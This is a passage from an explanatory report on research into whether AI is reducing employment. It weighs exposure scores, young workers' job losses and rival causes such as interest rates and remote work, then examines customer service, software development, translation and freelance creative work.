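The choice of exposure score explains part of the disagreement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their test with five scores and got broadly similar results. But with two of them, unemployment had risen about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. Both of those scores, like Dominski and Lee's, were based on AI models' ratings of tasks. AI models may be better at recognising the work that chatbots can do, since the people who rated abilities for Felten's score did so before ChatGPT existed. Or the AI-rated scores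 may put more weight on computing jobs, which had other troubles in these years.

The comparison group matters just as much. In Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data, 70% of the least exposed workers are men, and many work in construction and other physical trades. A construction slump would raise their unemployment and make office workers look safe by comparison, even if AI were eliminating office jobs.

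Comparing recent graduates as a group with other people can miss losses among those from the most exposed majors. Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. They found no significant relative increase in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors instead. It finds that employment of new graduates from the most exposed majors was initially down by 5 percentage points. Their earnings were initially down by 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

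Both could be right. If a fifth of graduates had exposed majors, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point. Graduates who take badly paid jobs also still count as employed.

People who change occupation also blur the results. An accountant who loses her job to AI and goes to work in a shop counts as employed in a less exposed occupation. If she then loses the shop job, she raises unemployment in the group that is supposed to be unaffected. AI may also lead firms to dismiss workers who are less exposed themselves. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker, who has a high exposure score, and two less skilled workers, who don't. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so she takes over tasks from the others and the firm dismisses one of them.

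Sample size is another problem, because the Current Population Survey wasn't designed to represent single occupations. If a survey reaches 60,000 workers, an occupation that employs one worker in 2,000 will have about 30 respondents, and one more lost job among them will raise its unemployment rate by more than three percentage points. Dominski and Lee therefore left out occupations with too few respondents and checked that their results held when they changed the minimum. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had payroll records for millions of people, which is one reason they could measure a gap among 22- to 25-year-olds that a household survey might miss.

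### How large an effect would have to be

Massenkoff and McCrory give a rough figure for what their comparison can detect. Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers would have to rise by about one percentage point more than among unexposed workers. If AI affected only that quarter, the effect on the national rate would be

national rise = 0.25 × rise in the exposed quarter

A quarter of the American labour force is about 42 million people.

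| Extra rise in the exposed quarter | Extra people unemployed | Rise in the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 210,000 | 0.13 points |
| 1 point | 420,000 | 0.25 points |
| 3 points | 1.3 million | 0.75 points |

AI could therefore have put about 400,000 more people out of work without a clear sign of it in this comparison.

The national unemployment rate alone is even less sensitive to job losses from AI. It was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Unemployment in the least exposed fifth of occupations has risen by 0.85 points since 2022, presumably with little connection to AI. AI would need to raise the national rate by about that much before anyone could suspect an effect from that rate alone. This is roughly the last row of the table, where unemployment in the exposed quarter doubles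 from 3% to 6%. Massenkoff and McCrory call such a doubling a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", and it would show up clearly in their comparison. For national unemployment to reach 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, the rate in the exposed quarter would have to rise by about 23 points if everyone else were unaffected.

An inaccurate exposure score makes small effects even harder to detect. Suppose AI raises unemployment by 2 points for a quarter of all workers, but only half of them are in the quarter with the highest scores. Average unemployment in the top-scoring quarter then rises by 1 point. The other affected workers make up one-sixth of the remaining workers and raise that group's average by a third of a point. The measured gap between the two groups is two-thirds of a point, which is only a third of the true effect and below the limit of detection. Surveying more people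 would help, but detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many respondents.

### What the scores have predicted

Among workers of all ages, exposure scores have not reliably predicted which occupations would lose jobs by late 2026. Depending on the score and the comparison, exposed occupations show small losses, gains or no change. The scores have been better at predicting where people use AI. They may also have identified the occupations whose unemployed workers now search longest for a job, but this evidence is only months old and can't yet separate the effect of AI from other causes of slower hiring in office work.

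The studies that find no detectable effect are good evidence against a collapse of office employment so far. They can't rule out a loss of a few hundred thousand jobs, or losses at some firms offset by gains at others. SIEPR notes that about 5% of firms in Census Bureau data report that AI has affected their employment, with as many reporting an increase as a decrease. The average effect may be close to zero, but some people at the firms that cut jobs could still be out of work because of AI.

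## Whether AI caused the fall in young workers' jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's payroll records, the clearest job loss that researchers have linked to AI exposure. Critics quickly offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) lists interest rates, over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. These causes would have affected different jobs at different times, so researchers can test them against the data. AI probably explains part of the gap since about 2024, but it is a poor explanation for how the fall in jobs began.

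### Trouble before ChatGPT

If jobs exposed to AI were already doing worse before employers could use ChatGPT, something else must have started the decline. Frank and colleagues tested this in a January 2026 paper, which they revised in October. They used monthly unemployment benefit records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in 22 occupational groups were to be claiming benefits.

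Office workers normally claim unemployment benefits much less often than construction workers. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk of unemployment rose during 2022 but levelled off after ChatGPT's release in November. If AI were the cause, the risk should have risen faster after the release. GitHub had opened Copilot to the public in June 2022, but a tool for programmers can't explain why claims also rose among office clerks and engineers.

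Most new graduates can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and this difference also appeared before ChatGPT's release.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed 238 million American postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in the result because it sells AI, but the dates are easy to check.

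They also doubt that firms could have replaced beginners so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. Firms couldn't build ChatGPT into their own software until March of that year, and OpenAI didn't launch a business version with stronger data protection until August.

Employers might have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, suggest this as a reason for the early decline, since a firm can leave a junior job empty long before it has software to do the work. But expectations are hard to observe. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring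 plans to match. Expectations also can't explain much of the fall in postings in the spring of 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry was thinking about chatbots.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues agree that exposed jobs were losing ground before ChatGPT. They found that between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, because the pandemic hurt office work less than other work. That relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had returned exposed jobs roughly to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

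This makes the two sides easier to reconcile. The decline that Frank and colleagues date to early 2022 may have been mostly a return to normal, but that should have stopped at the end of that year. Firms that have hired too many people may then hire too few for a while, though three and a half years is a long time for such a correction.

### Interest rates and slow hiring

Iscenko and Curto Millet blame the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022. Expensive borrowing makes firms postpone projects and the hiring that goes with them. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to rates. In the least exposed fifth, the share is under 2%.

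Frank and colleagues found support for this explanation. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations seemed to rise a lot after ChatGPT's release when they ignored interest rates. But once they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's rate, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Construction employment responds strongly, while jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive than others. In the August 2026 revision, accounting for this sensitivity changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

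Neither test is conclusive. Frank and colleagues used a single national interest rate, which rose sharply in the year ChatGPT appeared, so their calculation can't easily separate the effect of higher rates from that of ChatGPT. The Stanford estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may understate how much the rate rises of 2022 hurt office work.

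In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper, Tucker (2026) uses government employment records to estimate that interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. Tucker found no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, ranked separately for each state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

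The Stanford gap also kept widening after interest rates levelled off and then fell. This is good evidence against interest rates as the cause, but it is weaker than it looks because young workers' employment takes years to adjust to a change in hiring. Suppose an occupation hires everyone at 22 and nobody leaves before 26. If hiring falls by 20% in spring 2022 and stays there, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 is down 5% after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four. The gap can therefore widen without its cause getting stronger. But a widening gap does mean that hiring in exposed jobs has stayed low compared with other jobs, which is hard to explain by interest rates that have since fallen.

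Iscenko and Curto Millet use similar arithmetic to argue that a general hiring slump can seem to target beginners. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, while the other age groups stay the same size as younger colleagues age into them. They also found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. If AI were replacing only juniors, we would expect junior postings to have fallen more.

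The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young people's difficulties in the job market between April 2023 and December 2025 to the general fall in job openings, and a smaller but meaningful share, especially among new graduates, to demand for AI-related jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In these groups, exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires, so a general slump should have affected both about equally.

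When they compared young workers in exposed jobs with colleagues at the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They now think that causes other than AI explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date fits AI's development better, since companies had by then had more than a year to adopt it, but the estimates have become less stable with newer data.

### Over-hiring, remote work and education

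Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022. A tax change that year also made software development more expensive, because firms could no longer deduct its full cost immediately. Neither can explain most of the Stanford gap, which hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

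They also accounted for several other differences between occupations. The table shows, in percentage points, how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. The two columns cover firms with continuous records since 2018 and since 2021.

| Difference accounted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
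| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that he suspects remote work. Managers may be reluctant to train a beginner over video calls. OPB also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

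Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) similarly found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened a lot once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings, so the different data may explain the different results.

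The Stanford gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is evidence against remote work or outsourcing being the only explanation, since work is easiest to send abroad when nobody has to be on site. The causes may also reinforce each other. Firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because their work was already digital.

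Education is the one factor that greatly reduces the gap. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, while in the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell by about half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other, where the remaining gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also warn that education could explain the pattern.

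The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less prepared. If that is what hurt them, the smaller figures are closer to the effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Suppose AI cut young employment by 18% in every job that needs a degree and left all other jobs alone. Comparing graduate jobs only with one another would show no gap between them.

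The Stanford team looked separately at occupations with few and with many graduates and found mixed results. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so poorly prepared graduates can't fully explain the fall. Where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs, as it would if something had hurt all graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat their estimates that do and don't account for education as the ends of a plausible range, roughly 9 to 18 points in their main sample.

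### A smaller gap in national surveys

The gap is also much larger in ADP's records than in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two from 2022 to 2024, the latest year available. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, in percentage points.

| Industries | ADP | American Community Survey |
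|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The survey's overall figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the two sources have very similar results for the office industries where AI should matter most. They differ mostly in schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows much better employment for young people in exposed jobs than the other source does.

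Part of the difference between the survey and ADP's data may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered how many people each respondent represents. Counting every respondent equally more than doubles the survey's overall gap, to 4.7 points, but that is still far below ADP's. ADP's sample also has few small firms, so some young people may have found jobs exposed to AI at employers it doesn't cover. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs young people have lost nationwide, even if AI fully explains it at the firms in the sample.

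### New graduates

Studies of graduates avoid some of these problems by following people instead of jobs. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* found initial losses of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings for the most exposed majors. It scored each major by the jobs its graduates had entered before ChatGPT, so later changes in hiring couldn't affect the ranking. It then compared graduating classes across majors, using earnings records that cover people wherever they work.

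*College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the same industries, and the other half from graduates moving to different industries, mainly lower-paying ones such as shops and restaurants. The losses shrink in later years but don't disappear. A fall of 13% is about what economists would expect from graduating into a severe recession.

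This is stronger evidence of harm than evidence that AI caused it. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) points out that earnings in the most exposed majors had weakened before ChatGPT was released, and that the study can't separate AI from other causes. Computer science is one of the exposed majors, and its graduates depend on an industry that was cutting back anyway. Hill still thinks it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse for people starting their careers.

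Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared that summer with other summers. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result.

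The two studies can both be right because they measure different things:

| | *Graduating into Disruption* | Fairlie and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | Those from the most exposed tenth of majors | All those aged 22 to 25 |
| Outcome | Any paid work in the first quarter after graduation, and earnings | Being without a job and wanting one |
| Comparison | Less exposed majors, before and after ChatGPT | Earlier summers and other groups of workers |

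If the most exposed majors produce a tenth of graduates, their 5-point loss adds at most half a point to unemployment among all graduates. In a survey of 1,000 graduates with 7% unemployment, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way.

Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, but three of those four summers came after ChatGPT's release. If graduates' prospects worsened in 2023 and stayed bad, 2026 would look normal next to 2024 and 2025. Their result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, when AI agents were spreading, but weak evidence about any lasting loss before then. They also found some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available, which fits Deming's explanation.

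Other figures on graduates are ambiguous. Gioino cites the New York Fed, which put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and the share in jobs that don't require a degree at 42%. According to *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, that share has risen slightly over three years but is below its 2017 level. EPI doesn't think AI is driving the weak market for graduates. Smith (2026) concludes in the Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

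Frank and colleagues even found an advantage in studying subjects that AI is good at. They used university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework overlapped with AI's abilities. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found work sooner, and those who entered highly exposed jobs started on higher pay. This doesn't contradict the Census result, because graduates who get exposed jobs may be doing well even if fewer of them get one. Frank and colleagues left out anyone who hadn't started a job within three years, and their pay finding covers only people who got an exposed job. They also used a model's estimates of salaries, while the Census researchers had actual earnings.

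### Firms that adopt AI

A more direct test is whether junior jobs disappear at the firms that use AI. The firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so the Stanford team couldn't check this. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

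Junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing. The fall in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring and was larger in AI-exposed occupations. AI-exposed tasks also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior jobs.

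The obvious problem is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Adopters are only 3.7% of the firms but have about 16% of the employment, so they are much larger than average, and large firms may have had their own reasons to stop hiring juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to deal with this in several ways:

- They compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a bad year that hurt everyone at the firm wouldn't count. The junior decline was again about 9%.
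- They allowed for different junior and senior trends in each industry, which should account for much of the technology slump.
- They tested whether interest rate changes affect juniors more at adopters than elsewhere and found no evidence of it.
- They lined firms up by the date of their first such advertisement. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before, started falling about six months after, and was 8% lower after two years.

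The last comparison is the most convincing. In the main comparison, a firm that first advertised in 2024 counts as an adopter in 2023, so some of the decline may have come before the firm used AI. But even a fall that begins after adoption may have another cause. For example, a new chief executive who wants a smaller workforce might hire an AI specialist and freeze junior recruitment as part of the same plan.

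Research on Britain by Bouke Klein Teeselink also links AI to lower junior employment, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. A British study found less hiring for more exposed jobs even within the same firm. In a comment on Iscenko and Curto Millet's article, a researcher who worked on the study argued that interest rates affect whole firms, so they can't explain a difference between jobs inside one. That rules out a simple version of the interest rate explanation, but a firm short of money may still cut some kinds of job before others. For instance, it might stop hiring for new software projects but keep replacing warehouse staff who leave.

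In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that adopted chatbots weren't responsible for the fall in young people's employment. The studies measured different kinds of adoption. A Danish employer might only have encouraged staff to use a chatbot, while the American adopters were recruiting people to change how the firm worked. The American kind of adoption would plausibly affect hiring sooner, but the American result could also come from the type of firm that recruits such people.

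Brynjolfsson and colleagues could at least compare whole states. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where people use it least. It fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South. But many technology companies are based in the West, so this comparison has the same weakness.

### Evidence that would settle the cause

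The rival explanations predict different things for the next few years:

| Main cause | What should happen to the gap |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | It narrows after rates fall |
| Pandemic over-hiring | It stops widening once firms have corrected their staffing |
| Remote work | It stays largest in remote jobs and narrows if people return to offices |
| Disrupted schooling | It narrows as less affected students graduate |
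| AI | It grows where AI takes over new tasks and may spread to more experienced workers |

The trend in the gap through mid-2026 did not match what the first two explanations predict. The next two or three years should be more informative. If hiring in exposed jobs fell once and then stayed low, the gap should stop growing once nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 has started work under the new conditions, which will be soon. Continued growth after that would mean that hiring was still getting worse.

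Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records of every worker's job, age and occupation, which would show whether young people are finding jobs exposed to AI at firms outside ADP's sample. Researchers would also need to know when each employer began using AI and for which tasks.

An experiment could come closest to showing whether AI caused the fall. A company with hundreds of similar offices could give AI agents to half of them, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later, while local managers decided how many juniors to hire. Random selection would avoid the problem that adopters already differ from non-adopters. However, managers who knew the agents were coming might cut junior hiring in advance, which would hide part of the effect.

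## What has happened in the most exposed occupations

The 19% gap among young workers combines data from hundreds of occupations, and AI may have affected each differently. Customer service, software development, translation, creative work and clerical work all have high exposure scores, but they differ in how much labour AI saves, how much more customers buy when the price falls, and whether someone must take responsibility for the result.

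### Customer service

AI systems now answer customers' questions by chat and phone, look up orders, arrange refunds and summarise a conversation for the person who takes over. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do almost everything a representative does online.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, updated on 21 October 2026, shows that employment of customer service representatives has fallen noticeably since November 2022 among people aged 22 to 30 and grown in every older group. These figures group workers by age, not by time in the job. Call centres hire people of all ages, so a 45-year-old representative may be as new as a 23-year-old one. If AI replaces inexperienced staff, employment should also be falling among older recruits, but the dashboard can't show whether it is.

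An early study of AI in customer support gave beginners reason to be hopeful. Brynjolfsson and two other researchers followed agents at a large call centre as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations. Agents' productivity rose by 15% on average, according to SIEPR's summary, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour. The most skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. The call centre introduced the assistant in stages but not at random, so this was not a true experiment. However, later studies of writing and programming also found that weaker workers gained a lot.

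That study dates from 2023, and the assistant only advised a person who still handled the conversation. Even so, a firm could still employ fewer beginners with a tool that helps them. If a novice resolves 30% more issues an hour, 77 novices can do what 100 did before, and the firm needs all 100 only if customers bring it 30% more issues.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of more than 800 agents. Klarna used outside contractors for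 much of its customer service, so most of the lost work would not have appeared as layoffs at the company. All these figures come from Klarna, which had an interest in impressing investors before it sold shares to the public in 2025.

Klarna's experience fits Richmond's observation that many people still prefer to talk to a person. Richmond's classification leaves this preference out because neither the law nor the work requires a human. A company can ignore the preference if its competitors do too, or charge extra for a human agent. Difficult complaints are more likely to provide lasting work, because someone needs the authority to make an exception.

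Rising demand probably won't protect these jobs. A phone company that halves the cost of answering a call doesn't get twice as many calls, because customers rarely buy phone support for its own sake, though shorter queues might encourage some people to ring more often.

### Software developers

Employment of software developers shows a similar split by age. In draft slides for a January conference, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. In October 2026, the Stanford dashboard still showed a large decline for that group, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for older developers.

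Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since narrowed. This doesn't necessarily mean that beginners are in demand, because a firm that stops hiring its lowest-paid recruits raises the average pay of the young people it still employs.

Overall employment in coding-heavy occupations kept growing, but more slowly than before, according to Federal Reserve research cited by SIEPR. Postings for software jobs on Indeed rose by 14% in the year to April 2026, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). But in June 2026 software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs were back to about the same level as before the pandemic, the Indeed Hiring Lab reports.

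### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers at the company, covering 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

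The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Other things changed at the company over those months, so He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use the tools raised it by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows over time, but the size of AI's contribution is still less certain than the doubling of output.

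People with a numerical target may meet it without getting more done. The engineers don't appear to have done so by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired mistakes that AI had made.

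Beginners gained no more than senior engineers. Output rose by 27% among engineers in the lowest grade and by 42% among senior engineers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are less encouraging for beginners than those of the call centre study or of an early experiment with GitHub Copilot in which less experienced programmers gained most. Managers' output rose most, by 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had nearly stopped programming start again.

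The extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to software for help:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
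| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Nearly a third of changes were therefore going through without any human review. The share that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests quality didn't collapse. However, this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

The company doesn't seem to have responded by employing fewer programmers. If total pull requests tripled while the number per developer doubled, the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers or other staff who had rarely submitted code before. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $10,000 a year, which is still low compared with a salary.

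He and his colleagues think other companies should expect smaller gains, because the company they studied put no limit on AI spending and sells products that include AI. Even there, the gains were much larger in newer code. In code from before 2022, the estimated increase in output was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study of GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, follows the effect of AI beyond pull requests to finished releases that customers can use. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

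The effect grew with each generation of tools. Software that completes a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. With agents that work alongside the developer, the increase was 140%, and with agents that work alone as well, it was 180%. But most of the gain disappeared on the way to a finished product:

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
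|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly code substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. (This measures how easily one input can replace another, and is different from the elasticity of demand. At zero, extra code would be useless without more human effort.) Suppose finished software depends equally on code and on human effort, each set at 1 before AI. Then

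output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the code and people work as much as before, output rises by 21%. If AI writes ten times as much code, output rises by 26%, and no amount of extra code can raise it much further.

This supports the view that people will keep most software jobs, as long as the later steps still require human work. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to automate review, one of those steps. If other firms do the same and quality does not fall, much more of the extra code could reach customers. Employment would then depend more on how much software customers want.

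### How much more software people want

Richmond's estimates put software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, but the estimates come from an OpenAI model, not from sales data. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence from actual use. They counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and Google's store for browser extensions, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all in the fourth store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience.

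The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Many apps are also free, so making them more cheaply can't lower their price, and people have limited time to spend on their phones. Demand for consumer apps therefore doesn't look nearly elastic enough to keep everyone employed.

Lower prices could increase demand for business software. A small manufacturer that could never afford its own stock-control program might order one if it cost a tenth as much. App stores don't show this demand, because they leave out most software that companies buy or build for their own use. The slow growth in developers' total employment suggests that demand has more or less kept up so far, but it could also mean that employers haven't yet adjusted their staffing to what AI can do.

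### Translators

Machine translation was widely used long before ChatGPT, so its effects on translators can be studied over a longer period than AI's effects on the other occupations here. Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 47% estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate between 2010 and 2023. For each additional percentage point of use, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimate that the profession would otherwise have added some 28,000 more jobs. Demand for foreign languages in job advertisements also grew more slowly.

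Places where people often use Google Translate may differ in other ways that matter for translators, such as immigration or tourism. The study also ends in 2023, so it mostly measures the effect of a tool much weaker than the language models of 2026.

Pay is harder to track than employment, because many translators are self-employed and don't appear in payroll records such as ADP's. Clients increasingly send them machine translations to correct, and usually pay less per word for this work. Suppose a translator used to translate 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word, earning $250. If correcting a machine translation pays 5 cents a word, she must correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. If careful checking limits her to 4,000, she earns $200, although she produces 60% more.

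People now translate far more text, including web pages and restaurant reviews that nobody would have paid a translator for. Demand for translation is elastic in that sense, but AI does nearly all the extra work by itself, so the added demand creates few jobs.

Translators keep an advantage where mistakes can have serious consequences. A hospital patient who doesn't speak the doctor's language can't tell whether a machine translation gives the right dose, and a court may require a sworn translation. Buyers often can't judge a translation, which is a reason to pay someone who takes responsibility for it.

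### Marketing, writing and graphic design

AI writes advertisements, product descriptions and newsletters, and makes illustrations and logos. The first signs of lost work came from websites where clients hire freelancers for single jobs. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in exposed fields such as writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than those in other fields, and freelancers with a record of good work fared no better. On another large platform, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that postings for writing and coding work fell 21% compared with postings for work that relies on manual skills. After image generators appeared, postings for graphic design and similar work fell 17%.

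Effects should appear early on freelance platforms, because a client can stop using a freelancer from one week to the next without laying anyone off. Some clients may have moved their business off the platforms, so the platforms' losses could overstate the decline in paid work. But these studies cover the period when chatbots were new and much worse at the job.

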